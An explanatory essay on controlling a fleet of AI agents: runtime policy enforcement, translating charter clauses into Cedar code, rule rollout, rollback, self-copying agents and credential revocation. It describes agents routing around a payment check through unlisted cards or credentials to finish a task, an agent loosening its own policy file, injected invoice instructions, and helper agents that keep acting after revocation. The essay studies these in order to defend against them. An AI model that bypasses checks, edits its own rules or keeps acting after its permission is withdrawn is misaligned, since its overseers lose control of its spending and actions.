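An agent may have good reason to read the customer database, and good reason to email someone outside the co-operative. If it reads the database and then sends the email, it may be leaking customer records, although neither step looks wrong on its own. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore define a rule as a function of the whole path an agent has taken:

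```
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

The result is the probability that the agent's next step would break rule j, though most practical rules return only 0 or 1. A is the agent's identity and registered details, P_i is the sequence of steps it has completed in this task, and s* is the step it proposes to take. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data.

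An access list states which agents may use which tools, so its decisions depend only on A and the type of action in s*. It would let the agent read the database and then send the email. A prompt telling the agent not to combine the two only makes the combination less likely. Neither method works when the rule depends on something the agent can't see. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial firm that must keep advisers who know about pending deals apart from its traders. An advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then delegates a question to a trading agent. Both stay within their own permissions, but together they have breached that separation. The software making the decision can prevent this only if Σ records that the advisory agent has read the deal data.

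Clause 7(b) also depends on Σ, because the 24-hour total includes payments by the other 59 agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a commercial system made by a company with which two of them are affiliated. They acknowledge that the system may miss violations when many agents act at once, because its shared record can lag behind.

The framework also combines the scores from all the rules into one, using 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which gives the probability of at least one violation if the rules are independent. Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which could block an action that no single rule would have stopped. Nobody yet has the data to show that such scores are accurate probabilities, and the framework has not been tested in experiments. A charter's members would find yes-or-no rules easier to check.

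### Complete mediation

An outside check binds an agent only if every way of carrying out the action passes through it, a property security engineers call complete mediation. Mandato's design achieves this by having the services behind the proxy accept connections only from the proxy. Kaptein and colleagues call this enforced compliance. Under voluntary compliance, the agent asks for a decision before acting, but it can skip the request.

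The co-operative's agents may have several ways to spend money. A supplier's web shop might have the co-operative's card on file, or the accounting program might have its own payment function. An agent that can write and run code might find a credential on the computer and contact the bank directly. If the check covers only the bank tool, it could refuse a payment and the agent could still buy the same goods by card. The agent might do this just to finish its job, without trying to evade the rule. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto routes nobody anticipated.

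One missed payment route also makes the records misleading. The log would show a refused payment and no purchase, and the 24-hour total would leave out the card transaction. Members who suspended the supplier would believe they had stopped the spending when they had closed only one route. The co-operative should therefore start by listing every account, card and credential that can be used to move its money, then remove those that bypass the check.

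The check must also fail closed, meaning it refuses payments when it cannot reach the software that decides whether to allow them. Otherwise, a breakdown in that software would remove the limit at every enforcement point that relies on it.

### Clause 7 as code

Programmers can write a policy file in a policy language, such as Rego or Cedar. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used program that makes such decisions for other software. Cedar uses "permit" and "forbid" rules, with optional conditions introduced by "when" and "unless". It refuses any request that no "permit" rule matches, and a matching "forbid" rule always prevails. The main parts of Clause 7 might look like this in Cedar:

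```
permit (principal in Fleet::"delivery", action == Action::"pay",
        resource is Supplier);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource is Supplier)
when { resource.suspended };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource is Supplier)
when { context.cents > 50000 || context.total24h > 200000 }
unless { context.approvals >= 2 };
```

The code is short because other software supplies its facts. That software must include the payment under consideration in "total24h", along with the earlier ones. Cedar also returns only yes or no, so the program that calls it must detect when a payment lacks only approvals and ask the two members for them.

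The 24-hour limit catches an agent that splits a large bill into several payments on the same day, but not one that pays the same supplier 2,000 euros every day, or 14,000 euros a week. A supplier listed twice among the payees also gets two separate totals, although a person reading the clause would see one business.

The clause specifies euros, but the code compares only the numbers. If the payment tool reports amounts in the currency of the invoice, a bill for 490 pounds counts as 490 and goes through, even though it is worth more than 500 euros at recent exchange rates. Converting the amount first would solve this, but someone would then have to choose the source and date of the exchange rate.

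The approval requirement loses the most meaning when the rule is turned into code. The code checks only that the number of approvals it receives is at least two. Other software must establish that the approvals came from two different people named in Schedule A, that they cover this payee, amount and invoice, and that they are less than 24 hours old. If that software counts a thumbs-up in a group chat as approval, the policy does too. The code also doesn't determine whether a member who never opened the invoice has really approved it. The members should settle these questions in the charter so that they aren't left to the programmer.

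### Errors in translating prose into code

Members who can't write Cedar or Rego may ask a model to do it, and several studies have measured the results. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, translated 372 written rules into Rego. They accepted a translation only if it compiled, passed a style check, and allowed and refused the right requests in tests. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, compared generated Cedar policies with correct versions prepared independently, using a tool that covers every possible request. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested models on plain-language requests to change permissions, like those employees send to a help desk. Dang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 turn project rules into checking programs, and two reviewers examined a sample of 150.

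| Study | Model or method | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | Single prompt | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | Separate steps with automatic checks and repairs | 50.3% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | Direct translation | 66.0% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | Same model, with reviewed requirements and a verifier | 89.0% |
| Earlier study cited by Vatsa and colleagues | Non-reasoning models | 45.8% |
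| Earlier study cited by Vatsa and colleagues | Reasoning models | 93.7% |
| *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* | Weakest model tested | 24.2% |
| *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* | Strongest model tested | 96.9% |
| Dang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% |

The studies set different tasks and standards, so their figures should not be read as a ranking. The 15.3 per cent figure is especially low partly because a policy with the right meaning could still fail the style check. But many of the errors would matter in practice. With a single prompt, models got only 37.5 per cent of prohibitions right. They also dropped qualifications such as "for their team", and turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. The same kind of mistake in Clause 7 would let any two members approve a payment, even if Schedule A does not name them.

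Even a sound translation may only approximate the rule. In Dang and colleagues' study, 529 of the 823 checking programs do this. For example, the software project Django has a rule that summaries of changes should be in the past tense. The program that checks this looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. Its results matched a reader's on 99.6 per cent of more than 3,600 summaries. That is good enough for grammar, but the same error rate might be unacceptable for payments.

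Members can catch mistakes without reading code. The method in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) turns each extracted rule back into an English sentence. A model compares that sentence with the original, and a person reviews any rule the system flags. The co-operative could also publish sample payments with the result it expects for each. For instance, a payment of 620 euros with one approval should wait, and so should a payment of 490 pounds with none. Anyone could rerun the samples whenever the code changes.

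### Adding a model's judgement

Fixed rules also allow payments that a sensible person would question. Racioppi concedes that Mandato's constraints "bound authority, not judgment". An agent could pay a forged invoice for 480 euros without breaking Clause 7. A second model reading the invoice might detect that the bank details had just changed, or that a suspended supplier had returned under a new name.

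The evidence on models as judges is mixed. Yang and colleagues used one to decide whether agents had refused work or handed it to a person, which simple programs could not reliably detect. The model had to cite evidence for its answer to each fixed question, and people who checked a random sample found no errors. Chen used three models to judge whether summaries had preserved a rule. They agreed in 62 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on which two were compared, and one of the three judged that every summary had lost the rule. A model that reads invoices can also follow instructions hidden in them, as can the agent that pays them.

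Kaptein and colleagues insist that the final decision be deterministic, so that an auditor can reproduce it. They would treat a model's review as another step in the path that a fixed rule can require before a payment goes ahead. The co-operative could adopt this arrangement and let the reviewing model hold payments but never release one that Clause 7 has stopped. If the model missed a forged invoice, the fixed limits would still apply. But false alarms would take up members' time. If the model reviewed all 240 of the fleet's actions each minute and wrongly held 1 per cent of them, members would have 144 extra decisions to make an hour. Reviewing only the 12 irreversible actions a minute would reduce that to about seven.

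## Changing a rule while agents are running

Suppose the co-operative's members vote at a general meeting to lower the limit in Clause 7 from 500 euros to 300. When the vote closes, every enforcement point still applies the old limit, and some agents are partway through purchases they began under it.

### From the vote to the last agent

After someone publishes a new policy file, each enforcement point has to fetch it, load it and discard any decisions it stored under the old version. The delay depends largely on how many copies of the rules have to be replaced. Each installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fetches centrally managed settings at startup and then hourly. If each of the co-operative's 60 agents had its own copy of the rules and checked for changes hourly, at evenly spread times, the fleet would take about 7,200 actions under the old rules after publication. A single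 enforcement point in front of the bank has only one copy to replace. Kaptein and colleagues describe a central system of this kind, in which a change reaches all agents immediately and the log records the version in force at each step.

They also recommend a trial period in which the software records what a new rule would block without blocking it. *Agenra* (2026), which tests changes to agents' policies, found that a revision can break a sequence of steps the old policy allowed, and that this can be missed by checking requests individually or by relying on one successful run. A lower payment limit can go through a trial first, but the suspension of a supplier suspected of fraud has to take effect immediately.

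An update can also look complete when it isn't. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 runs after updates to skills, which are packages of instructions or code that an agent reuses. The registry listed the new version every time, but in 12 runs the agent still used the old one through a saved reference. One update was meant to stop a packaging tool from including hidden project files in its archives. When called through the saved reference, the tool packaged the requested document correctly but also included a hidden file, so checking that the task had succeeded would not have exposed the fault. Looking up the skill again, or verifying the reference before each use, solved the problem.

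The model's context also holds a copy of the rule. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent then wrongly answers that an order of 60 does not qualify. An agent that read Clause 7 before the vote could likewise keep preparing payments of 450 euros without seeking approval. An enforcement point with the new rule would hold those payments, so the result would be a delay rather than a breach.

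### The new enemy problem

Google's Zanzibar system checks who may open what in Drive, Photos, YouTube and other Google services. In *Zanzibar*, Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) explain how it answers most requests within milliseconds by keeping copies of its permission lists around the world. A copy may be several seconds old, which can cause what they call the "new enemy" problem.

Suppose Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document, then asks Charlie to add new text. When Bob opens the document, a server still using the old list lets him in. The harm is that Bob can read what Charlie wrote after Alice removed Bob. If the document hadn't changed, the old list would do little harm, since Bob was previously entitled to read it.

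Consulting the newest list every time would prevent this, but data centres around the world would have to synchronise before each answer. Zanzibar uses version tokens instead, which Google calls zookies. When Charlie saves his text, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may. Zanzibar checks the latest lists and returns a token that encodes the time of the check, and the application stores this token with the text. When Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the token with its request, and the server may only use a list at least as recent as the token:

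```
time of Bob's removal < time in the token ≤ time of the list used
```

Any list that meets this condition includes Bob's removal. If the nearest copy is too old, the server fetches newer data from further away. Pang and colleagues report that this is rarely necessary, because a nearby copy can usually satisfy requests with tokens more than ten seconds old, and these are about 100 times as common as requests with newer tokens.

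Version tokens would only partly protect the co-operative. Suppose members suspend a supplier at noon and it submits an invoice at 12:05. The invoice's token would prevent an enforcement point from judging it by rules from 11:55. But an invoice submitted at 11:30 has an 11:30 token, so an enforcement point could still judge it by the 11:55 rules. Google can tolerate this with documents because Bob may already have read the old text, whereas paying an old invoice has a new effect. *Sintr* (2026), a database design, is stricter and suits payments better because it checks each transaction against the latest policy version available when the transaction commits. The database must handle both payments and rule changes so that it can put them in order.

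Zanzibar also uses a single version of its configuration, the rules for interpreting its lists, throughout each request. One request can involve many servers, and if only some had loaded a new configuration, the answer could mix old and new rules. A monitoring program therefore tracks which versions are available on every server in a cluster, and each request uses one of those, so one server that is slow to load a new rule can delay it for the whole cluster.

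### Tasks begun under the old rule

Suppose an agent has ordered packaging for 450 euros, booked a courier to collect it and prepared the payment when the 300-euro limit takes effect. The co-operative has three options:

| Option | What happens to the payment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finish under the old rule | It goes through without approval | The old rule lasts as long as the longest unfinished task |
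| Re-check at each action | It waits for two members to approve it | Work already done may be wasted, and every action needs an up-to-date check |
| Halt | The agent stops and a person decides what to do | Harmless tasks stop too, and the courier may arrive for goods nobody has paid for |

Re-checking is reliable only if nothing relevant can change between the check and the payment. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, attempted 256 transfers against a shared budget with room for 50. When software checked each transfer and then carried it out as a separate step, about 80 went through. Their own system, MasuGate, prevents other transfers from changing the budget between the two steps, and it let through exactly 50.

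Re-checking can also waste people's decisions. In another test, some transfers waited one second for a simulated approval while others competed for the same budgets. When the software re-checked only at the end, the competing transfers had used the money and every pending approval was lost. Locking the whole system saved the approvals but stopped all unrelated work. MasuGate reserved the money for each pending transfer, which saved every approval and, with up to eight teams, let all unrelated work continue. With 64 teams, only 12 per cent of unrelated work finished within the one-second wait, compared with 18 per cent when MasuGate re-checked without reserving anything.

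Reserving the money does not settle whether an approval survives a change in the rule. Two members might approve a payment on Monday, and the general meeting might bar the supplier on Tuesday. The charter should say what happens then, perhaps in a new paragraph of Clause 7:

> (f) An amendment that narrows what agents may do applies to every payment not yet sent to the bank, including payments already approved. An amendment that widens what they may do applies only to tasks started afterwards.

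A stricter limit would then apply at the next action without stopping the fleet. Members could reserve a halt for when they no longer trust the agents themselves.

### When the rules cannot be reached

An enforcement point that loses contact with the policy service must either refuse actions (fail closed), which puts safety before availability, or allow them without a current decision (fail open). Google's services would have to deny people access if Zanzibar did not respond, so Zanzibar's designers aimed for very high availability. Pang and colleagues report that its availability exceeded 99.999 per cent over three years. At that level, failing closed would block about 100 of the co-operative fleet's actions a month. At 99.9 per cent, the policy service would be down for 43 minutes a month, and failing closed would block more than 10,000 actions.

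Many systems compromise by continuing with the last copy of the rules they received. By default, Claude Code starts without waiting for fresh managed settings. Administrators can make it exit if it cannot fetch them, according to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*. An old copy is adequate for rules that have not changed, but an enforcement point that has lost contact can't determine which have. Anyone who benefits from an old rule also has a reason to interrupt the connection. Racioppi's Mandato refuses actions once its revocation data passes a set age, so permissions lapse unless that data is refreshed.

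The co-operative can set different policies for different actions. During an outage, its agents could keep answering routine customer questions while payments and other irreversible actions wait. The agents should probably also be able to cancel a mistaken courier booking, because blocking the cancellation would leave the mistake in place.

### Returning to an earlier version

Restoring an old policy file to fix a problem in a new one can revive permissions that members have since withdrawn. Suppose version 14 works well, version 15 introduces an error in currency conversion, and version 16 suspends a dishonest supplier. If a programmer then notices the currency error and restores version 14, the conversion is corrected, but the agents can pay the supplier again.

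The programmer should instead publish a version 17 that takes the currency rule from version 14 and everything else from version 16. Enforcement points should also refuse any file with a lower version number than the one they hold, in case an attacker or a faulty backup supplies an old file. This would not stop someone from copying all of version 14 into a file numbered 17. The co-operative could guard against that by keeping suspensions in a separate list, so that restoring old rules would not change them.

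Restoring an agent's saved state carries a similar risk. In tests reported in *ACRFence* (2026), an agent repeated an already committed action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. A restore can also make a single-use approval valid again after the agent has used it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found related failures in five agent frameworks. An accurate saved state can still be unsafe to resume because it no longer matches what has happened outside the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

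### Agents that replace or copy themselves

Some agents can edit their own code, start modified copies of themselves or return to an earlier version. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with 100 units to spend whose two copies could spend 200 between them. Giving each of the co-operative's 60 agents its own quota creates the same problem.

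Zhu and Wang propose a ledger outside the agents' control that treats every new version or copy of an agent as a separate generation. A generation's identity combines its parent, the grant of authority it descends from, a hash of its definition and a serial number that the ledger has never used. The enforcement point checks the ledger before each protected action.

To replace an agent, the ledger bars the old generation and activates the new one in a single transaction, so a crash cannot leave both able to act. To copy an agent, it bars the original and divides the unspent budget among the copies. Throughout, it maintains this limit:

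```
spent by all generations + still held by active generations ≤ original grant
```

For instance, if a purchasing agent has spent 1,200 euros of a 2,000-euro grant, two copies might receive 500 and 300 of the remaining 800 euros. Each generation also carries the identifiers of all its ancestors. If the members revoke one of those identifiers, every descendant of that agent fails its next check, even if it was offline when they revoked it.

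Other rules stop old authority from returning. Each original grant has an epoch number, which increases when a new grant replaces it and can never decrease. A retired generation of the grant can never become active again. An agent rolled back to earlier code gets a new serial number and needs fresh approval, even if the code is identical, and the rollback does not restore money already spent. To prevent replays, the ledger records each request to act. If a request is repeated exactly, the ledger returns the original receipt and nothing more is spent. The ledger rejects a different request that reuses the same identifier.

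Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. The prototype decided all of them correctly through each of two interfaces. They also interrupted a replacement at 16 different points, and after every restart exactly one generation was active. A separate checking program rejected all 28 records that the researchers had falsified and resealed with new hashes.

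A simpler rule that limited each generation separately got 29 of the 32 cases right, and its three errors included the copied budget. Revoking permission only along recorded lines of delegation got 23 right. Zhu and Wang chose cases that would expose such differences, so the scores do not show how often each method would fail in practice. They also tried the prototype with two public systems for self-modifying agents, and each time it accepted the new generation and rejected the old one. Each trial involved only one new generation, and in one the researchers had scripted the change themselves. The prototype does not authenticate whoever sends it a command, which a working system would have to do.

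### Keeping agents away from their own rules

A policy file cannot restrain an agent that can edit it. An attacker who took over such an agent could raise the payment limit to 50,000 euros, make one payment and restore the limit, and the log would show a payment that complied with the rules in force. An agent with no bad intent might also loosen the rule if someone asked it to fix a payment that kept failing. Agents can safely propose amendments if they cannot adopt them. In Zhu and Wang's design, a new generation needs approval from someone the proposer does not control, so approval from a second account under the proposer's control doesn't count.

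An agent's definition, meaning its instructions, tools and settings, needs similar protection. Kaptein and colleagues' system records a hash of the definition when an operator registers the agent, then calculates it again at the start of each task. If the two hashes differ, the system rejects the agent before it can act. To change the definition, an operator has to register the agent again.

Zhu and Wang's version of the hash reveals changes only to the eight items it covers, which include the code, the choice of model, the memory policy and the enforcement settings. It would not reveal a change made after the task has begun unless the software repeats the check.

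A matching hash doesn't show that the definition is sound either. In recovery tests by Zhang and colleagues, comparing hashes missed the fault in 46 of 154 faulty runs. For example, an agent may be running approved code that has a defect.

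## Withdrawing an agent's permission

Amending Clause 7 leaves the agents' credentials in force, so the members have to withdraw those separately. They can give every service notice that a credential is void, or they can grant permission only in short leases and stop renewing them. Notice can take effect within a second, but it may never arrive. A lease ends on time even if every message is lost, but the agent can keep acting until then.

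### Giving notice

OAuth is a widely used standard for letting software act on someone's behalf. A server issues the software a token, which services accept as a credential. Many services verify tokens themselves by checking the issuer's signature and the expiry date. This is fast, but neither check shows whether someone has since revoked the token. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking who authorised a transaction, therefore also requires a live status check or a recent signed status report. How recent the report must be depends partly on the transaction's risk, so a payment might need a newer report than an address lookup.

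To revoke an OAuth token, the software sends the issuing server a request to invalidate it. Liu and colleagues point out that the OAuth standard describes a possible delay before the revocation reaches every server. A service can avoid this delay by checking the token with the issuer before every action, which is called introspection in OAuth. But every action then has to wait for a reply, and if none comes, the service must either allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

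Many of the tools that agents use don't support OAuth. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of these, 53 per cent relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. A static key typically has no expiry date, so it works until someone cancels it, and people often forget to. A survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 keys and other secrets in configuration files for MCP servers, and 2,117 of them were valid.

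Ganesan proposes keeping agents' keys in secure hardware, where a separate program controls them. If the organisation's identity system revokes an agent, that program destroys the agent's keys. The agent never has a key that it or a thief could copy, so destroying the original is enough to prevent new logins. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, and the program would still have to receive notice of the revocation before it could destroy the keys.

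### Letting permission expire

Suppose an agent's lease lasts for a time L and the agent renews it whenever it runs out. The members revoke permission at a moment unrelated to this cycle, and the issuer refuses the next renewal. If t is the time since the last renewal, the agent has L − t left. Since t is equally likely to take any value from 0 to L, permission survives for at most L, and on average for

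```
(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2
```

In practice, agents renew early so that a slow reply doesn't interrupt their work. If an agent renews every r seconds, with r shorter than the lease length L, its permission lasts between L − r and L seconds after revocation, or L − r/2 on average. A 60-second lease renewed every 30 seconds therefore lasts an average of 45 seconds after revocation, rather than the 30 seconds it would average if renewed only at expiry.

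Shorter leases require more renewals. N agents that renew every r seconds make N/r renewals a second, so halving the interval doubles the traffic. For the co-operative's 60 agents, renewing only when each lease runs out, the figures are:

| Lease length | Average survival after revocation | Renewals per minute | Most actions the fleet could still take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 | 14,400 |
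| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 12 | 1,200 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 60 | 240 |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 360 | 40 |

A server can easily handle even 360 renewals a minute. The bigger drawback is that the fleet depends on that server. With ten-second leases, a ten-second outage stops all 60 agents.

Both sides also need to agree on when a lease ends. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), a design for supercomputers, has the leaseholder count from when it sent its renewal request and subtract a safety margin. If a computer requests a 60-second lease at noon, receives it five seconds later and allows a two-second margin, it treats the lease as ending 58 seconds after noon. If it counted from the reply instead, a slow network would extend its permission.

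*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) measures how many actions an agent can take after its permission is revoked, instead of how long the permission survives. With a lease, the maximum is the agent's speed multiplied by the lease length. With notice, it is the agent's speed multiplied by the network delay. Parakhin favours a credential that the agent must renew after n uses, which allows at most n actions after revocation, however fast the agent works. In a simulation of an agent taking 100 actions per time step, a 60-step lease allowed 6,000 unauthorised actions, notice with a five-step delay allowed 500, and a cap of 50 uses allowed 50. These results follow directly from the formulas, and the figure for notice assumes that the message arrives.

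A cap on uses, like a quota for each agent, doesn't limit the total, so the co-operative's whole fleet could take 3,000 actions. It also sets no time limit, so an idle agent could save its last few uses for weeks. A credential that expires after 50 uses or one minute, whichever comes first, would limit both uses and time.

### Heartbeats

Some agents start others to help with a job. If an operator shuts down an agent that has started 50 helpers with one-hour tokens, the helpers can carry on for up to an hour. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls such helpers "zombie agents" and proposes making their permission depend on regular signals from the agent that started them.

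The parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. Each heartbeat carries the number of the current ten-second period. To use a service, a helper sends its latest heartbeat and its own credential. It also signs a random number that the service just supplied, which prevents anyone from reusing an old request. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the helper belongs to that parent and that the helper signed the request. These checks require only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the service can make them while cut off from the issuer. The operator can stop every helper by stopping the parent.

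Permission then survives for at most

```
Wmax + Δh + ε
```

Here Wmax is the greatest age at which services accept a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the difference between the parent's clock and the service's. Deochake recommends setting Wmax to 30 seconds and Δh to 10, which gives a limit of 40 seconds plus any clock error. A helper that holds the latest heartbeat will keep its permission for at least 30 of those seconds. Each heartbeat is about 168 bytes, so sending one to each of 60 agents every ten seconds would use about a kilobyte a second.

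Deochake tested the method on five agents built on GPT-4o-mini. After their parent was gone, agents with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds that the test recorded. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, as did the co-operative's fleet, and at that rate a full hour would allow about 14,000 calls. In another test with four levels of agents, stopping the one at the top cut off all 48 others within 16 seconds. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but this compares the 40-second limit with a one-hour token. The improvement over a five-minute certificate would be 7.5-fold.

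The method can also stop agents that nobody has revoked. In a simulation that lost 10 per cent of heartbeats at random, services refused 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests. Real failures are often not random, and an outage that blocks every heartbeat would stop a healthy fleet within 40 seconds. A parent can issue heartbeats in advance to cover such gaps, but its helpers could then keep working longer after it stopped. A slow clock can also delay revocation. In Deochake's tests, a service whose clock was 30 seconds slow accepted requests for 70 seconds after revocation.

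Heartbeats don't remove the need to notify services. Someone who steals the parent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, and the only remedy is to tell every service to stop trusting that key. Deochake also suggests that a parent could stop a single helper by no longer sending it heartbeats. But all of a parent's helpers use the same heartbeat, so the excluded helper could keep working if another helper gave it a copy.

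### When a revocation is complete

When the co-operative gives notice, the members need to know whether it has worked. Liu and colleagues number their six stages of revocation from C0 to C5:

| Stage | What has happened | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No other system knows about it |
| C1 | The issuer has queued a message | The message may not arrive |
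| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the message | The receiver may fail before storing it |
| C3 | The receiver has stored it | Gateways may still honour the old permission |
| C4 | Every listed gateway has installed the refusal and returned a receipt | A forbidden effect may still occur or go unnoticed |
| C5 | Independent records show no forbidden effect at any listed gateway during a stated period | Effects may occur elsewhere or later |

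They count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it and every gateway on a list fixed in advance has reached both C4 and C5. The intermediate stages help locate where a message got stuck, but they cannot show that the agent has lost its access.

Liu and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical cases in which the issuer and receivers produce identical records up to C3. In the first, every gateway then installs the refusal. In the second, one gateway never gets the message and lets a payment through. Software that uses only the records up to C3 must give the same result in both cases, so it either reports success wrongly in the second or can never confirm success in the first. It needs evidence from the gateways or a further guarantee, such as that gateways fail closed when they lose contact.

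The researchers then created this failure on 16 servers in Amazon's cloud. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. In each round, the researchers logged out a session, which triggered a revocation, then sent the same 225 calls to the gateways. During the faulty rounds, they blocked only the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways still let through all 112 calls assigned to them, each of which changed a file or a database. The other four gateways refused all 113 of their calls.

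All 30 faulty rounds gave this result, as did another 30 on a newly built set of servers. No calls got through when delivery worked normally or after the researchers removed the block. The proportion, 49.78 per cent, reflects how many calls they had assigned to the isolated gateways, so it is not an estimate of how often such failures happen in practice.

In one test, a live agent built on gpt-4.1-mini worked on ten tasks involving files and databases, twice under each condition, and the researchers revoked its permission after its first tool call. When the refusal reached the gateways, the agent tried 31 more calls, but all of them failed and it changed nothing. When the revocation reached only the receivers, the agent made 344 more calls and 145 changes. Only 4 of the test's 60 runs completed their task, so a more capable agent might produce quite different numbers.

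A complete verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period on the list. A route missing from the list, such as the web shop with the co-operative's card on file, could stay open unnoticed. The monitoring software also relies on the issuer's account of the early stages. The large experiment covered only one type of fault in one cloud region.

A second delivery channel may not help either. In a related test, the identity server treated an acknowledged message as delivered, so a receiver could not collect it again by another route. The co-operative should therefore keep resending a revocation until the gateways themselves confirm it. Short leases would also help, since a gateway that never received the notice would still refuse the agent once its lease ran out.

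### Permission from more than one source

Suppose the purchasing agent and the accounts team have both authorised the payment agent, which has delegated the filing of receipts to a third agent. If the members withdraw the purchasing agent's delegation, a common approach is to cancel the payment agent and every agent below it. The accounts team would then lose its filing as well as its payments.

*VERA* treats each delegation as a separate link, or edge, in a diagram of who has authorised whom. To withdraw a delegation, the software removes that edge and finds out which agents have lost every route back to a trusted source of permission:

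```
agents to stop = reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

G is the whole diagram, e is the withdrawn edge, and "reach" means all the agents that a trusted source can get to by following valid edges. In the example, removing the edge between the purchasing and payment agents doesn't stop the payment agent or the filing agent, because both still have a route from the accounts team. Without that route, both would have to stop.

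Liu, Yu and colleagues tested VERA on records of 500 runs of agent workflows. They selected 320 cases in which an agent that lost one authoriser still had another. VERA kept the agent working in all of them, whereas cancelling the subtree always stopped it. The definitions predict both outcomes, so the test mainly shows that the software works. A more informative finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input included an agent with more than one authoriser, although the researchers had designed the workflows themselves.

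An organisation that cancels permissions only in its own systems can make the opposite mistake and leave some agents running. If the payment agent has delegated work to a courier company's agent, the co-operative's records may not show the delegation, so the courier's agent keeps working. In 1,960 simulated withdrawals, this approach stopped exactly the right agents 49 per cent of the time. It failed in all 880 cases where an agent that should have stopped belonged to another organisation.

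When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the software has to calculate their effect together. Suppose both the purchasing agent and the accounts team withdraw their permission from the payment agent. If the software considers each withdrawal separately, it treats the other permission as still valid, and the payment agent keeps working. It has to remove both permissions before checking whether any other chain of permissions still reaches the payment agent. In tests on random diagrams, combining the results of separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have lost its permission in about 21 per cent of the batches of withdrawals.

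VERA's formula treats permission from any one valid source as enough. Clause 7 requires two approvals for a large payment, so the loss of either should stop it, but the formula would still allow the payment if one approval remained. VERA is also unsuitable when someone has stolen an agent's key, because everything the agent has authorised is then suspect. VERA determines only which agents should stop, and other software has to tell them.

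Long chains of delegation also need limits on time and scope. In Ganesan's design, an agent can delegate only part of its own permission, and that part can't outlast the original, so a helper can't turn a one-minute lease into an hour's access.

### Closing every route to an effect

The payment agent may still be working on a job from the purchasing agent, so letting it keep its permission creates another problem. In Zhu and Wang's case of the queued message and the outside reservation, the worker has permission from two sources, A and B, and has an unfinished job from A. If the members revoke A's permission, shutting down the worker would also stop B's jobs, but letting it keep running could allow A's job to go ahead under B's permission.

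Zhu and Wang solve this by recording which permission each job depends on. If permission A is withdrawn, a job that has been using A but could rely on B instead can switch to B, but only after a fresh authorisation decision and without expanding the job. A job that needs both has to stop. This handles Clause 7's two approvals, which VERA's rule cannot handle.

To withdraw A's permission, the system first makes a cut, which records in a permanent ledger that A's current permission has ended. From that moment, nobody can issue, delegate or widen permission based on it. The cut doesn't stop jobs that already have A's permission, so each service that can cause an effect must also install a fence, after which it refuses anything that relies on A's old permission.

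Some effects may still occur between the cut and the fence. For each one, the service has to provide a receipt showing that it accepted the request before the fence was in place. The system also has to account for messages in transit, because a message may be travelling between two services when the first reports that it has nothing left to send and the second then reports that it has received nothing. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message its own identifier and match every message sent under A's permission to a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.

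A verifier examines all this evidence and returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means A's old permission cannot cause any new effects at the listed services. "Not-Quiescent" means the verifier has found a specific problem, such as an open job. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout never changes either of the last two verdicts to "Quiescent".

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 cases. In five of these, a worker had already scheduled an effect when the system tried to stop it:

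| Action taken | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The worker acknowledged the request, but the effect went through |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | The effect went through |
| Cut and fence | 2 | The service refused the effect |

The fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded its records before the cut. Of the 17 cases, six ended in "Quiescent", three in "Not-Quiescent" and two in "Indeterminate". The other six were the two with cancellation only and four that tested how the software handled repeated requests and invalid records. All 17 had the expected results, and a separate checking program rejected all 44 falsified records it received. But the test ran locally, with no outside services and only simulated effects, so it doesn't show whether real banks and suppliers would provide the necessary evidence.

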